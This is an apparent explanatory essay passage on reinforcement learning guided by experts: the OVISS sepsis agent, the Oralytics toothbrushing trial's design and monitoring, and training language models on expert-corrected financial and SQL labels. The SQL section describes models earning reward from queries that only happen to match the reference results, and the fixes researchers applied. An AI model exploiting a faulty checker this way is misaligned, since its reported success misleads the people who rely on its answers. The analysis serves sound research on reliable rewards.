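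Hidden confounding could also explain the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor would have to raise both the chance of following the agent's rule and the risk of death by roughly 45 percent to explain it fully. Such a factor seems possible in septic shock, since the data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control, and both can affect survival.

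Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs are another reason for caution. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites a combined estimate of 5 percent lower mortality, with a range from 13 percent lower to 4 percent higher. It concludes that OVISS found a larger benefit than doctors would expect from those trials, although better timing might explain some of the difference. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, suggests that survival depends mainly on how ill patients are when they start the drug, not on the exact timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

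### Testing on new patients

None of these studies shows that patients benefit when doctors follow the AI Clinician or OVISS. Every survival estimate for the two agents comes from patients whose doctors had never seen the agent's advice. The simulated ward study tested real doctors, but the advice was invented and the patient was a mannequin.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, finds that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses. Researchers still evaluate new sepsis agents on old hospital records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) scores its agent partly by how often it agrees with clinicians, so the agent loses points whenever it chooses a better treatment than they did.

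A randomised trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho should help answer the question of when to start vasopressin. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, each hospital switches between two strategies. One recommends vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kg per minute, and the other once it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The OVISS agent's median starting point of 0.20 lies between the two thresholds.

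If the lower threshold saves lives, the trial will support the agent's general preference for starting sooner, but it won't show that the agent can pick the right moment for an individual patient, because both strategies use a fixed threshold. To test that, researchers would need to randomise patients between doctors who see the agent's advice and doctors who follow a good fixed rule, with an ethics board's approval and a way to stop early if patients came to harm. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS team plans to introduce its agent in real clinical settings before expanding nationally. This comparison would be most useful before that expansion, while some hospitals still don't use the agent.

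## A toothbrushing coach in a clinical trial, and its ethical review

Oralytics, a phone app that works with an electric toothbrush, contains an agent that learns during a clinical trial when to send people prompts encouraging them to brush. A badly timed prompt is unlikely to hurt anyone, so researchers can let the agent learn on real patients instead of from old hospital records.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The team enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), adding about five every two weeks. Each patient took part for 70 days.

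### Two decisions a day

An hour before each participant's usual morning and evening brushing times, the agent decides whether to send a prompt, for a total of 140 decisions per person. Other software randomly picks the prompt's content, such as a gift for the participant, a gift for their favourite charity or feedback on their recent brushing.

The agent observes four things: whether it is morning or evening, how well the person has brushed over the past week, how often they have received prompts over that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. It then estimates how much more reward it would get from sending a prompt than from not sending one:

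$$r(s,\text{send}) - r(s,\text{not send}) = f(s)^\top \beta$$

Here $f(s)$ lists the four observations and a constant, and $\beta$ lists the weight of each. The agent keeps a range of plausible values for $\beta$ instead of a single estimate. It is more likely to send when sending is the better choice under more of those values. This is a version of Thompson sampling.

The probability of sending a prompt always stays between 0.2 and 0.8. Over 140 decisions, a participant can therefore expect between 28 and 112 prompts, whatever the agent learns. The limits make the agent send some prompts it predicts will be useless and withhold some it predicts will help. This gives researchers examples of both choices in every kind of situation, which they need to measure a prompt's effect.

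Early every Sunday, the agent updates $\beta$ using data from everyone who has joined so far. All participants share the same $\beta$, so people who join late get an agent that has already learned from others. For the first few weeks, until 15 people had joined, it chose prompts using only starting values the team had set.

### A reward that includes the cost of a prompt

Dental and behavioural scientists helped design the reward, as Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*. It starts with a brushing score:

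$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180)$$

$B$ is the number of seconds the person brushed, and $P$ is the number of seconds they pressed too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap at 180 means the agent gains nothing from over-brushing. The team considered including how evenly people brushed the four quarters of the mouth, but the sensors recorded this in only about 82 percent of sessions in an earlier pilot.

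People who get too many prompts may start to ignore them. The agent can't discover this by itself because it ignores how a prompt affects later days, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. The team accepted this limitation because 140 noisy decisions per person are too few to learn such delayed effects reliably. Instead, the scientists added a cost $C$ that applies only when the agent sends a prompt:

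$$R = Q - C, \qquad C = \xi_1\,[\bar B > 111 \text{ and } \bar A > 0.5] + \xi_2\,[\bar A > 0.8]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. $\bar B$ is the person's average brushing score over the past week, and $\bar A$ is the share of decision times at which they got a prompt, with recent days counting slightly more. The first condition reflects the scientists' belief that people who already brush well get annoyed sooner. In 2022, the team planned to set both $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ to 100, but left them open to revision.

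An invented participant averages 120 seconds and has received prompts at 60 percent of recent decision times. Tonight she would score 100 seconds without a prompt and 120 with one, but the prompt would also trigger the first penalty. The agent's reward is $120 - 100 = 20$ if it sends the prompt and 100 if it doesn't, so it should not send it.

The penalty stands in for a prompt's later effects, which the agent can't detect. Suppose one prompt too many halves the effect of every prompt for the following week. If the agent sends eight prompts that week and each adds 10 seconds instead of 20, she loses 80 seconds of brushing to gain 20 tonight. If she averaged only 40 seconds of brushing, the same prompt would carry no penalty and be worth sending.

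The agent can only approximate this rule because its estimate is a weighted sum of the observations, which can't reproduce a penalty that applies only when two conditions are both true. Some of the penalty will therefore affect its decisions about people just below the thresholds.

### Simulated participants

The team tested candidate agents in simulation before finalizing the design. They fitted a model to each person in ROBAS 3, an earlier study that recorded brushing but sent no prompts. Each model predicts whether the person will brush and, if so, how well. ROBAS 3 had data from 13 people when the team tested the penalties, and later from 31.

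Because nobody in that study had received prompts, the researchers had to assume how people would respond. In their simulations, a prompt never made the next brushing worse. Once the agent crossed the thresholds in $C$, prompts kept only 80, 50 or 0 percent of their effect for the next week. The effect recovered if the agent sent fewer prompts.

The researchers ran 100 simulated trials of 72 people for each combination of penalties. The agent with no penalties did worst in every version. This is unsurprising because the simulated people tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds that trigger the penalties. The result shows that the penalties help if the scientists are right about when people tire, but it doesn't test that assumption.

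The best penalties also depended on whom the team wanted to help. For the quarter of participants who brushed worst, the best value of $\xi_1$ was zero, because these people rarely brushed well enough to trigger that penalty. The planned values were a compromise between the needs of average and worst-off participants.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that they used simulations to make some design choices, including the size of the penalties and whether participants should share one $\beta$. They used earlier data and expert judgement to decide what the agent observes, the form of the reward and the limits on the probability of sending a prompt.

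### When the scientists overruled the data

The starting values for $\beta$ came from a pilot in which nine people each took part for 35 days. The pilot data suggested that, on average, a prompt lowered the brushing score by 57 seconds for someone who had not opened the app the day before. That figure applies to a morning prompt, with recent brushing and prompts in the middle of their ranges. Having opened the app the day before added 53 seconds to the effect of a prompt.

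The scientists kept the 53 but replaced the −57 with zero, reasoning that a prompt should either help or make no difference to the next brushing. They were probably right to distrust a large negative effect measured in nine people. But because they changed only one of the two numbers, the agent started the trial with an estimated gain of 53 seconds for someone who had opened the app, whereas the pilot's averages add up to a loss of about 5 seconds. The team also halved the spread of plausible values around the zero, so it took more data to shift the agent's estimate.

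### Why staff could not improve the agent during the trial

The US National Institutes of Health paid for the trial and requires researchers to register such trials in advance. If staff change an agent partway through, other scientists can't repeat the study or tell exactly which treatment the participants received. Trella and colleagues therefore tried to rule out major unplanned changes. The agent's weights could change every week, but always by the same method.

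This makes expert guidance much less adaptable than in the football game, where professional goalkeepers could report a failure and the agent could practise that situation within hours. If Oralytics participants had tired of prompts sooner than the scientists expected, the team could not simply have raised the penalties, and improvements to the timing of prompts would also have had to wait. The agent acts an hour before the brushing times people report. Gazi, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) later proposed, in *SigmaScheduling*, taking into account how uncertain a person's brushing time is.

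Sharing one $\beta$ was another compromise, since people may respond differently to prompts. After the trial, the team used the trial data to build a new simulation and compared a shared agent with a separate agent for each person. The shared agent averaged 69.7 seconds per decision time and the separate agents 69.4. Trella and colleagues conclude that sharing was worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds is too small to matter for dental health.

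### The ethical review, step by step

Reviewing an agent that keeps learning takes more than one approval. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) set out how to protect participants and keep the data usable in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) turned this into broader guidance in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*. For Oralytics, the safeguards were:

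1. Ethics board approval. UCLA's institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, approved the protocol and the consent procedures.
2. Consent. Participants had to be adults who agreed to let the toothbrush collect data at home for ten weeks.
3. Limits on burden. The agent could send at most two prompts a day, and the penalties and the 0.8 limit discouraged it from sending that many.
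4. Advance specification. The public registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), appeared ten months before the main trial began.
5. Live monitoring. Software emailed the engineers when it detected a fault, and staff checked a dashboard every day to see how many prompts each person was getting.
6. Graded responses. Red faults harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data and need immediate attention. Yellow faults stop the agent from learning or choosing properly and are less urgent. Green faults need only a written record, so that analysts can allow for them later.
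7. Safe fallback. The team decided in advance what the system would do when part of it failed.

The fallback was a schedule stored on the participant's phone. Every morning, the agent planned prompts for the rest of the 70 days, and the phone downloaded the plan when the participant opened the app. If they didn't open it, the phone kept following the old plan. Each plan was based on current observations for the first day and partly guessed ones for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, it used a 50 percent chance of a prompt.

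This kept prompts coming during a breakdown, but it also made the agent adapt least to people who had stopped using the app. Staff texted anyone who had not opened it for five days, and phoned if another five days passed.

Consent is harder to judge. Someone who joined in October agreed to be guided by a policy that did not yet exist and would depend partly on how other participants brushed their teeth. The published entry criteria mention consent to data collection but don't explain how staff described the learning agent. A consent form could describe the range of prompts a person might get and how other participants' data would affect those prompts.

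### Faults during the trial

The automatic checks caught three kinds of yellow fault:

| Fault | Days | People affected per day | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software went down | 4 | 23–24 | Phones followed the last stored plan |
| The agent lost access to its own database | 3 | 1–5 | Sent each prompt with a 50 percent chance |
| App data was missing or unreadable | 8 | 1 | Stored the data but left it out of learning |

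Some app data was missing because, as more people joined, the agent requested data too often and the software that supplied it stopped responding. This problem would have been hard to find in advance. The engineers reduced the number of requests.

Staff found a fourth fault when they saw on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The software between the agent and the phones had not waited long enough for the plans and had sent out blank ones. Engineers fixed this the next business day.

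The 2024 monitoring paper reports that the agent caused no red faults up to that spring, but this depends on how the team classified faults. They recorded the blank plans as green because the agent itself was working, although a participant with a blank plan would get no prompts. Another engineering error made the data from seven of the 79 participants (9 percent) unusable, which would seem to fit the definition of a red fault, whichever part of the system caused it.

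Staff also never detected a participant who had received a prompt at every decision time for a week, or at none, though some such weeks should have happened by chance. The middle half of recorded prompt rates ran from 20 to 45 percent. At a rate of 30 percent, a participant would receive no prompts in about one week out of 150, and the trial covered about 790 participant-weeks. Staff checked by hand, so they may have missed a few of these weeks.

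Trella and colleagues also describe MiWaves, a 2024 trial in which a similar agent sent prompts to 122 young adults to help them reduce their cannabis use. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the software didn't update the agent's list, so one person received the decision meant for another. Engineers corrected this within a day. After a computer twice ran out of memory, they added an automatic warning, and when it later went off, they added more memory. Repairs like these are compatible with a fixed design because they make the system do what the researchers had registered.

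### What the agent learned

The trial data suggest that skipping brushing was a bigger problem than brushing too briefly. Participants scored zero at 48 percent of decision times but averaged about 131 seconds when they did brush.

Trella and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned anything real in 16 situations. For each one, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no benefit in that situation, then checked whether the agent's estimates in the actual trial looked different from those in the simulations.

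The agent learned that prompts were worthwhile in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It also learned not to send prompts in the morning to people who brushed fairly well, had already received several prompts and had opened the app. The agent's starting estimate for this second group was a gain of 53 seconds, which the trial data overturned.

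The agent also seemed to learn that morning prompts helped people who brushed poorly and had received several prompts, but the simulations in which these prompts had no benefit produced much the same pattern. Without that check, this third result could have been mistaken for evidence that the prompts helped.

These results describe the agent's estimates and don't measure dental health. The agent learned from a reward with penalties subtracted, so a low value for a prompt could reflect the penalties as well as the prompt's effect on brushing. The paper leaves the effect of prompts on brushing to a separate analysis that the team specified in advance. Because the agent chose at random within its limits, that analysis can compare brushing after a prompt with brushing after none. The analysis can't show whether a learning agent is better than a fixed schedule of reminders, because every participant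 had the same agent.

### The follow-up trial

The team planned to start a randomised trial in spring 2025, but the start was delayed. BiotechHunter's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists a start in November 2025, and a later record on Decentrialz gives January 2026, with completion expected in September 2027. The team plans to enrol 230 patients at two community clinics in California.

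According to the trial description on MedPath, both groups get ordinary instruction and feedback on their brushing for 19 weeks. One group also gets personalised coaching, in which an agent adjusts the timing, frequency and content of the messages. Comparing the groups should show whether the coaching as a whole improves brushing. But the coached group also gets extra educational material and small rewards, so an improvement might have little to do with reinforcement learning. A third group that got the same messages on a fixed schedule would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the added material and rewards.

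### What an ethics board can and cannot judge in advance

Before anyone joins, a review board can read the reward, the consent form, the fallback rules and the limits on prompts, but not the policy participants will encounter in the sixth month, because that policy depends on data nobody has collected yet. Trella and colleagues say that researchers can fully validate such an agent only after the trial ends. They also point out that an agent can harm people even when the team has followed the usual ethical rules, for example by sending so many prompts that participants drop out, or so few that they lose the benefit.

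The board can still judge the extremes of what the agent could do. For Oralytics, these are an average of 112 prompts over ten weeks and an average of 28. If both are acceptable, the board doesn't need to know which policy the agent will learn. This reasoning works because a prompt is nearly harmless. An agent that had to give a drug at least 20 percent of the time, whatever the patient's condition, would be much harder to defend. Trella and colleagues say that trials with risky actions should restrict what the agent can do according to the participant's current state.

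A board can also learn little from documents about how separate programs will behave once they run together. The blank plans, the blocked data requests and the swapped decision in MiWaves all came from the connections between an agent and other software. A board can't predict such faults, but it can ask whether someone will notice them and how quickly. Monitoring also has delays, since staff can't tell that someone got too many prompts in a week until the week is over.

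A gap in the 2026 guidance matters more than any of these faults. The guidance defines yellow faults as technical failures, such as unreadable data, and explicitly excludes poor starting values and changes in the population. An agent that ran without technical failures but learned the wrong lesson would trigger an alarm only if it sent far too many or too few prompts. The guidance comes from the people who built and ran these systems and is mainly for other developers, so it doesn't cover how a board can check what an agent has learned.

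Many trials already have an independent data and safety monitoring board, which watches for harm during the trial. The board could examine the agent's weights and participants' results at set dates and follow rules, written before the trial, for when to switch to the 50 percent fallback or stop. Because the rules would be part of the registered design, using them would not count as an unplanned change.

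## Language models trained on the judgement of investors and database specialists

Oralytics got its reward from a sensor in a toothbrush, but no sensor can measure whether a news article is worth an investor's time, so a program that sorts articles has to learn from people's answers. In two projects from 2026, researchers trained large language models to match the answers of investors and of database specialists. In both projects, experts had little time, and many of the answers the researchers started with were wrong.

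### How an answer key becomes a reward

Both projects used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model answers a question, and a program compares the answer with a label, the answer that people have recorded as correct. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common version of the method, the model answers each question several times, and the program scores every answer against the rest of the group:

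$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers. Suppose 4 of 16 answers match the label. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each matching answer scores +1.73 and each of the others scores −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the rest less likely.

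If the label is wrong, the same calculation reinforces the mistake. When 12 of the 16 answers are right and 4 contain the error recorded in the label, the 4 wrong answers get the +1.73. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that the model can only learn a wrong label that it sometimes produces itself. If none of the 16 answers match the label, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them. Plausible labelling errors are therefore the most harmful, because the model is more likely to produce them.

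### Six tasks from an investor's day

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, tested whether language models could do the sorting that investment analysts do before they start reading. The team works at AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater, and collaborated with Thinking Machines Lab, which sells the training service they used. There were six tasks:

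- decide whether a financial article is relevant to a senior investment professional
- decide whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going
- decide whether a research document helps answer an investor's question
- decide whether a research document is all boilerplate or includes analysis specific to that issue, and find the last page of that analysis
- find where the boilerplate starts in a document
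- find where the boilerplate starts in an email

Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. In one example, an article about a threat of new tariffs on China was relevant to US markets, but one about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was not, even though both combine geopolitics and finance.

The researchers first gave leading models a prompt that only stated each task. Then investors wrote fuller instructions and changed how some tasks were set up. The models did better when they could sort articles into "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant". A small company's stock market listing, for instance, is financially relevant but too minor to interest an investor who follows whole economies.

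| Model (release date in 2026) | Plain prompt | Experts' prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT 5.4 (March) | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT 5.5 (April) | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | 45.6% | 78.0% |

The experts' prompts raised accuracy by 24 to 32 percentage points without any training. This was the largest effect of expertise that the study measured. Automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise accuracy further. But no model reached 80 percent accuracy, the level at which investors said they could trust a system in their daily work.

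### Sending disputed labels to investors

To train a model of its own, the team bought labels from vendors whose staff were not investors. Models trained on them performed poorly, and the models' written reasoning led the researchers to discover that many labels were wrong. Having investors relabel everything would have been expensive, so Bridgewater AIA Labs used a trained model to choose which examples they should check:

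1. Train a model on the non-experts' labels.
2. Have it answer the same examples again.
3. Send investors only the examples where its answer differs from the label.
4. Correct those labels and train on the result.

When a model can't reproduce a label from its own training data, the example is probably either hard or mislabelled. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, of which 1,000 are random slips and 500 come from a habit of marking every stock market listing as interesting. The model's output differs from the label for 900 of the slips and for 600 correctly labelled but difficult documents. Investors then check 1,500 examples instead of 10,000 and fix 900 errors, but they miss the other 100 slips and all 500 listing errors.

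But the model has learned the habit too, so its answers match those 500 wrong labels and no investor sees them. To catch such errors, a team could also send investors a random sample of the cases where the model's answer and the label match. In this example, a sample of 200 would contain about 14 wrong labels, probably enough to reveal the habit. The Bridgewater team does not describe such a check, or report how many labels investors reviewed or changed.

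### Labels, recipe or both?

The trained model started from Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights are public. It averaged 84.7 percent on documents kept out of training, compared with 78.2 percent for the best leading model. The error rates were therefore 15.3 and 21.8 percent:

$$\frac{21.8 - 15.3}{21.8} \approx 0.298$$

The reported 29.8 percent reduction in mistakes amounts to 153 mistakes per 1,000 documents instead of 218. The trained model also cost 13.8 times less per task to run.

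It is tempting to credit the investors' labels for the whole improvement, but the researchers also changed how the model trained. Plain GRPO produced what they call a massive jump but still fell short of 80 percent. They report three further gains:

- Alternating between tasks, with one batch of examples per task, improved accuracy by 12.1 percent over mixing all the tasks in every batch.
- A different formula for updating the model (CISPO) improved it by 10.1 percent over the standard one.
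- Penalizing the model for drifting from a "teacher", an earlier version of itself, improved it by 3.1 percent when the team kept updating the teacher instead of using the original model throughout. Every 20 steps, the current model became the new teacher if it had set a new record on validation data.

The researchers don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Either way, if the first two apply to the final model, losing either one would have put it below 78.2 percent, which is worse than a good prompt did, even though the model was trained on good labels.

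The team also removed parts of the recipe one at a time, but they didn't report training the final recipe on the uncorrected labels, so the study can't show how much the investors' corrections contributed. They describe poor results with the vendors' labels, which suggests that the corrections mattered, but they give no score for that version.

### Agreement with one firm's investors

Accuracy in this study means agreement with Bridgewater's investors. That is a sensible measure for a tool those investors will use, but it doesn't show that the model finds information that makes money. The study also doesn't report how often two investors agree with each other. The model is about as good as a colleague if they agree on 85 percent of documents, but much worse if they agree on 98 percent. Silver and Sutton's argument about human prejudgement also applies, because the model gets no reward for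 picking out a story that investors wrongly dismissed.

Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to both kinds of filtering mistake, even though analysts can skip a dull article that gets through but won't know about an important one that was rejected. Before relying on such a filter, a firm should regularly have someone read a sample of the rejected articles.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the figures come from the firms' own evaluation and that both firms have an interest in selling their product. Su and colleagues conclude that newer general models are barely improving on these tasks. Their table supports this for Claude Opus, which gained 0.8 points between February and May, but GPT gained 2.4 points in seven weeks. A few more gains of that size would erase the trained model's lead in accuracy, but not its cost advantage.

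### An audit of 2,500 database questions

ReViSQL, a project led from the University of Illinois, provides the comparison missing from the Bridgewater study. It trains models to translate questions such as "how many male users have posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes?" into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The training questions come from BIRD, a public collection that supplies each question with a reference query, used as the label, and notes explaining terms specific to the question's database.

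Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, describe how SQL experts audited about 2,500 randomly chosen examples:

1. An AI reviewer, based on OpenAI's o3, looked for errors and suggested corrections.
2. An expert worked through a checklist before reading the AI's report, so as not to depend on it, and then drafted a correction.
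3. A second expert checked the example and the draft independently.
4. If they disagreed, a third expert revised the correction. Three experts met to settle any conflict that remained.
5. A program checked that the corrected query returned a result and that it differed from the original query's result.

The experts found at least one error in 61.1 percent of examples. They corrected 52.1 percent of the reference queries, 26.2 percent of the questions and 18.2 percent of the notes. For example, the reference query for the question about tweets used a threshold of 10 likes instead of 1,000. It also counted each man once for every popular tweet he had posted.

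When the AI reviewer flagged an error, it was right 90.6 percent of the time, but it caught only 24.5 percent of the errors people found. If those rates apply per example, it would have flagged about 410 of the 2,500 examples and missed about 1,150 of the roughly 1,530 with errors. Checking only the flagged examples would have saved experts most of their time but left about three-quarters of the errors in place.

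Bridgewater's team selected disputed examples by a different method, so its miss rate could be much lower, but the audit shows why that rate needs measuring. Experts also make mistakes. The second expert rejected 16.2 percent of the first-round corrections, and some examples took four rounds. Each example needed at least two expert reviews, which would take more than 800 hours in total even at ten minutes per review.

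### Correct results from incorrect queries

Correcting the labels doesn't help if the program that compares answers accepts wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, treats wrong labels and faulty checkers as separate sources of error. The usual checker for SQL runs the model's query and the reference query on one database and rewards the model if the results match, so a wrong query can earn a reward if it happens to return the same results on that database.

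In one case, the question required the average value of a customer's orders, but the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. If a customer placed two single-item orders, for $20 and $40, the correct query and the model's query would both return $30. If another customer placed one order for items costing $10 and $20 and a second order for a $30 item, the average order would still be $30, but the average item price would be $20. A model trained only on the first customer's data would get full reward for a query that gives the wrong answer for the second.

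Zhu and colleagues checked the queries rewarded during training with VeriEQL, a program that searches for a small database on which two queries would give different results. In a pilot run of 300 training steps, 32.8 percent of the positive rewards went to queries that were not equivalent to the reference query. The share did not fall as the model improved.

They first changed the reward for such queries from 1 to 0.8. They kept most of the reward because VeriEQL doesn't support every SQL feature and sometimes runs out of time. If it can't determine a result, the query still gets 1.

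GRPO's formula can magnify this small deduction. If 8 of 16 answers are correct and the other 8 are lucky, the rewards average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the correct answers score +1 and the lucky ones −1. But if 8 answers are wrong, 4 are correct and 4 are lucky, the lucky ones score about +0.8 and training still reinforces them. The deduction therefore becomes more effective, without being adjusted, once the model has stopped making obvious mistakes.

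The second change concerns the notes. One question asked what percentage of certain recipes were sodium-free, and its note defined this as sodium = 0. The model counted recipes with sodium below 5, probably because US food labels use a similar threshold. If no recipe in the database has sodium between 0 and 5, both queries give the same percentage and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the model to follow the note.

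Zhu and colleagues now require the model to turn each note into an explicit requirement before writing the query, and to check the finished query against every requirement. The model loses 0.1 for breaking one of these rules. Ignored notes caused 8 of 33 failures in a pilot, and 1 of 23 after the change.

### What the corrections were worth

The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, another model with public weights, and tested it on 498 questions. Experts had corrected only the reference queries in one version of the test, and had also corrected the questions and notes in the other. Zhu and colleagues give some results only as differences, so the scores marked "about" come from subtraction.

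| Training | Reference queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 81% | about 85% |
| Original data, with both reward changes | about 74% | about 80% |
| Corrected data, ordinary reward | 88.6% | about 90% |
| Corrected data, with both reward changes | 91.4% | 93.8% |

Training on the original data made the model worse, even though that dataset was 3.8 times larger than the corrected one. With both reward changes, corrected data raised accuracy by 17.1 points on the first test and 13.9 on the second. The reward changes added 2.8 and 3.8 points. The researchers tested the two changes only together, so their separate effects on final accuracy are unknown.

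The harm came from specific mistakes that the model copied. Many reference queries failed to remove duplicates, as in the tweet example. A model trained on the uncorrected data removed duplicates correctly in only 5 of the 30 test problems that required it.

Training on corrected data also raised the scores of a second model, Qwen3-235B, by 12 and 14 points on two harder sets of questions from outside BIRD. This is good evidence that the experts taught the model something general about writing queries, not just how to answer BIRD's questions. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) concludes that checking data carefully may now improve results more than further engineering around the model. It cites an earlier version of the study, which reported gains of 8.2 to 13.9 points from corrected data.

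*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (2026), the same team's summary of the project, emphasizes a different finding. When the model wrote 16 queries and chose one that gave the most common result, it scored 92.97 percent on the first test, just above the human score of 92.96 percent. Generating 16 queries raised the cost from $0.035 to $0.56 per question, still only 12 to 15 percent of the cost of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which scored in the mid-80s.

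The comparison with people is weaker than the one with other models. The human score comes from BIRD's test set, which has different questions from the model's test. The model's test had 498 questions, so its true accuracy could be from 90.4 to 94.9 percent. The human score may also be unreliable. Experts had to correct 16 percent of the reference queries in the model's test. If BIRD's test set has a similar error rate, people who wrote only correct queries would probably have scored below 93 percent.

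Zhu and colleagues examined 64 of the model's remaining failures and attributed 44 to questions with more than one reasonable reading. One question was about "Fresno schools", and the model searched the city while the reference query covered the county. A specialist would ask the client which one they meant.

### How many wrong labels can training tolerate?

Some earlier research suggested that expert correction was hardly necessary. In one widely discussed result, a model trained on maths problems whose labels were supposedly all wrong came within 5 percent of one trained on correct labels. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (August 2026) re-examines that claim.

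In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of the "wrong" labels by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one on record, and sometimes the checker didn't recognize the same answer in a different format. With help from GPT-5 Pro, they removed 16.4 percent of the examples for these reasons and retrained the model on the rest.

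The model now scored 8.5 to 10 percent lower than one trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training on random numbers as labels made the model worse than it had been before training. With half the labels wrong, five algorithms meant to make training more robust did not consistently beat plain GRPO.

Few projects have labels that are all wrong, so the results for smaller shares of wrong labels are more useful. In Zhu and Kang's maths tests, making 10 percent of the labels wrong lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percent. They also checked 600 BIRD examples and corrected the 62 percent that had errors. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower after training on the original versions than on the corrected ones.

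*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more optimistic results. The experiments replaced correct labels with the model's own most common mistake, which should be an especially harmful error. With up to 30 percent wrong labels, results stayed close to those with clean labels in most settings. One model tolerated 70 percent in maths and science, while other combinations of model and subject got worse at 50 percent.

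*Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on how well the reward separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$J = \text{share of right answers rewarded} - \text{share of wrong answers rewarded}$$

If $J$ is above zero, errors mostly slow learning, and if it is below zero, more training makes the model worse. This description fits a checker that errs at random, because the right answer still earns more reward over many attempts. A wrong label, however, penalizes the right answer every time the question comes up, so $J$ can't be above zero for that question, and the model can learn the right answer only from other questions.

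That may explain why BIRD's errors did so much damage. Many of its examples omit the step that removes duplicates, so other questions don't correct the mistake. Paying experts to check every label is clearly worthwhile when more than half the examples contain errors and the same mistakes recur, though it may gain only a point or two in maths data with a few scattered errors.

Bridgewater AIA Labs partly funded both Illinois studies, and Daniel Kang, who worked on both, holds posts at the university and the firm. The conclusion that expert-checked data is essential suits a company whose advantage is its experts' private judgement. But the Illinois researchers released their data and code, so others can repeat the tests.

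### Agents that learn when to ask

In the projects described so far, people decided which examples an expert would see. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make that decision themselves. In their system, HILA, three copies of a small language model work on a problem over three rounds. In each round, an agent can endorse another agent's answer, write a new one or ask an expert. It earns a reward for a correct answer, minus a small penalty for writing a new answer and a larger penalty for asking the expert.

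Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the agent loses 0.1 for writing its own answer or 0.3 for asking an expert who is right 95 percent of the time. Asking yields an average reward of $0.95 - 0.3 = 0.65$, so the agent should write its own answer only if its chance of being right is above 75 percent. When the agent asks, training also teaches it to reproduce the expert's solution, so it may not need to ask about similar problems later.

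Agents asked the expert less often as training went on. Requests fell from 29 to 17 percent of decisions on grade-school maths and from 19 to 5 percent on general knowledge, while accuracy rose on both. Most of the improvement came from learning the expert's solutions. Training only the decision to ask raised accuracy by 0.2 points on grade-school maths and 2.2 on general knowledge, and lowered it by 0.8 on competition maths.

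The "expert" in these experiments was usually GPT-4o-mini. HILA beat ten other methods, but those had no outside expert, so the comparison favours HILA. A fairer test used the trained model alone. It scored 82.1 percent on grade-school maths, up from 72.8 percent before training.

Yang and colleagues then brought in 20 PhD students from fields including computer science, engineering and economics. The students wrote their solutions in advance, and the system retrieved them when needed.

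| Who solved the problems | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
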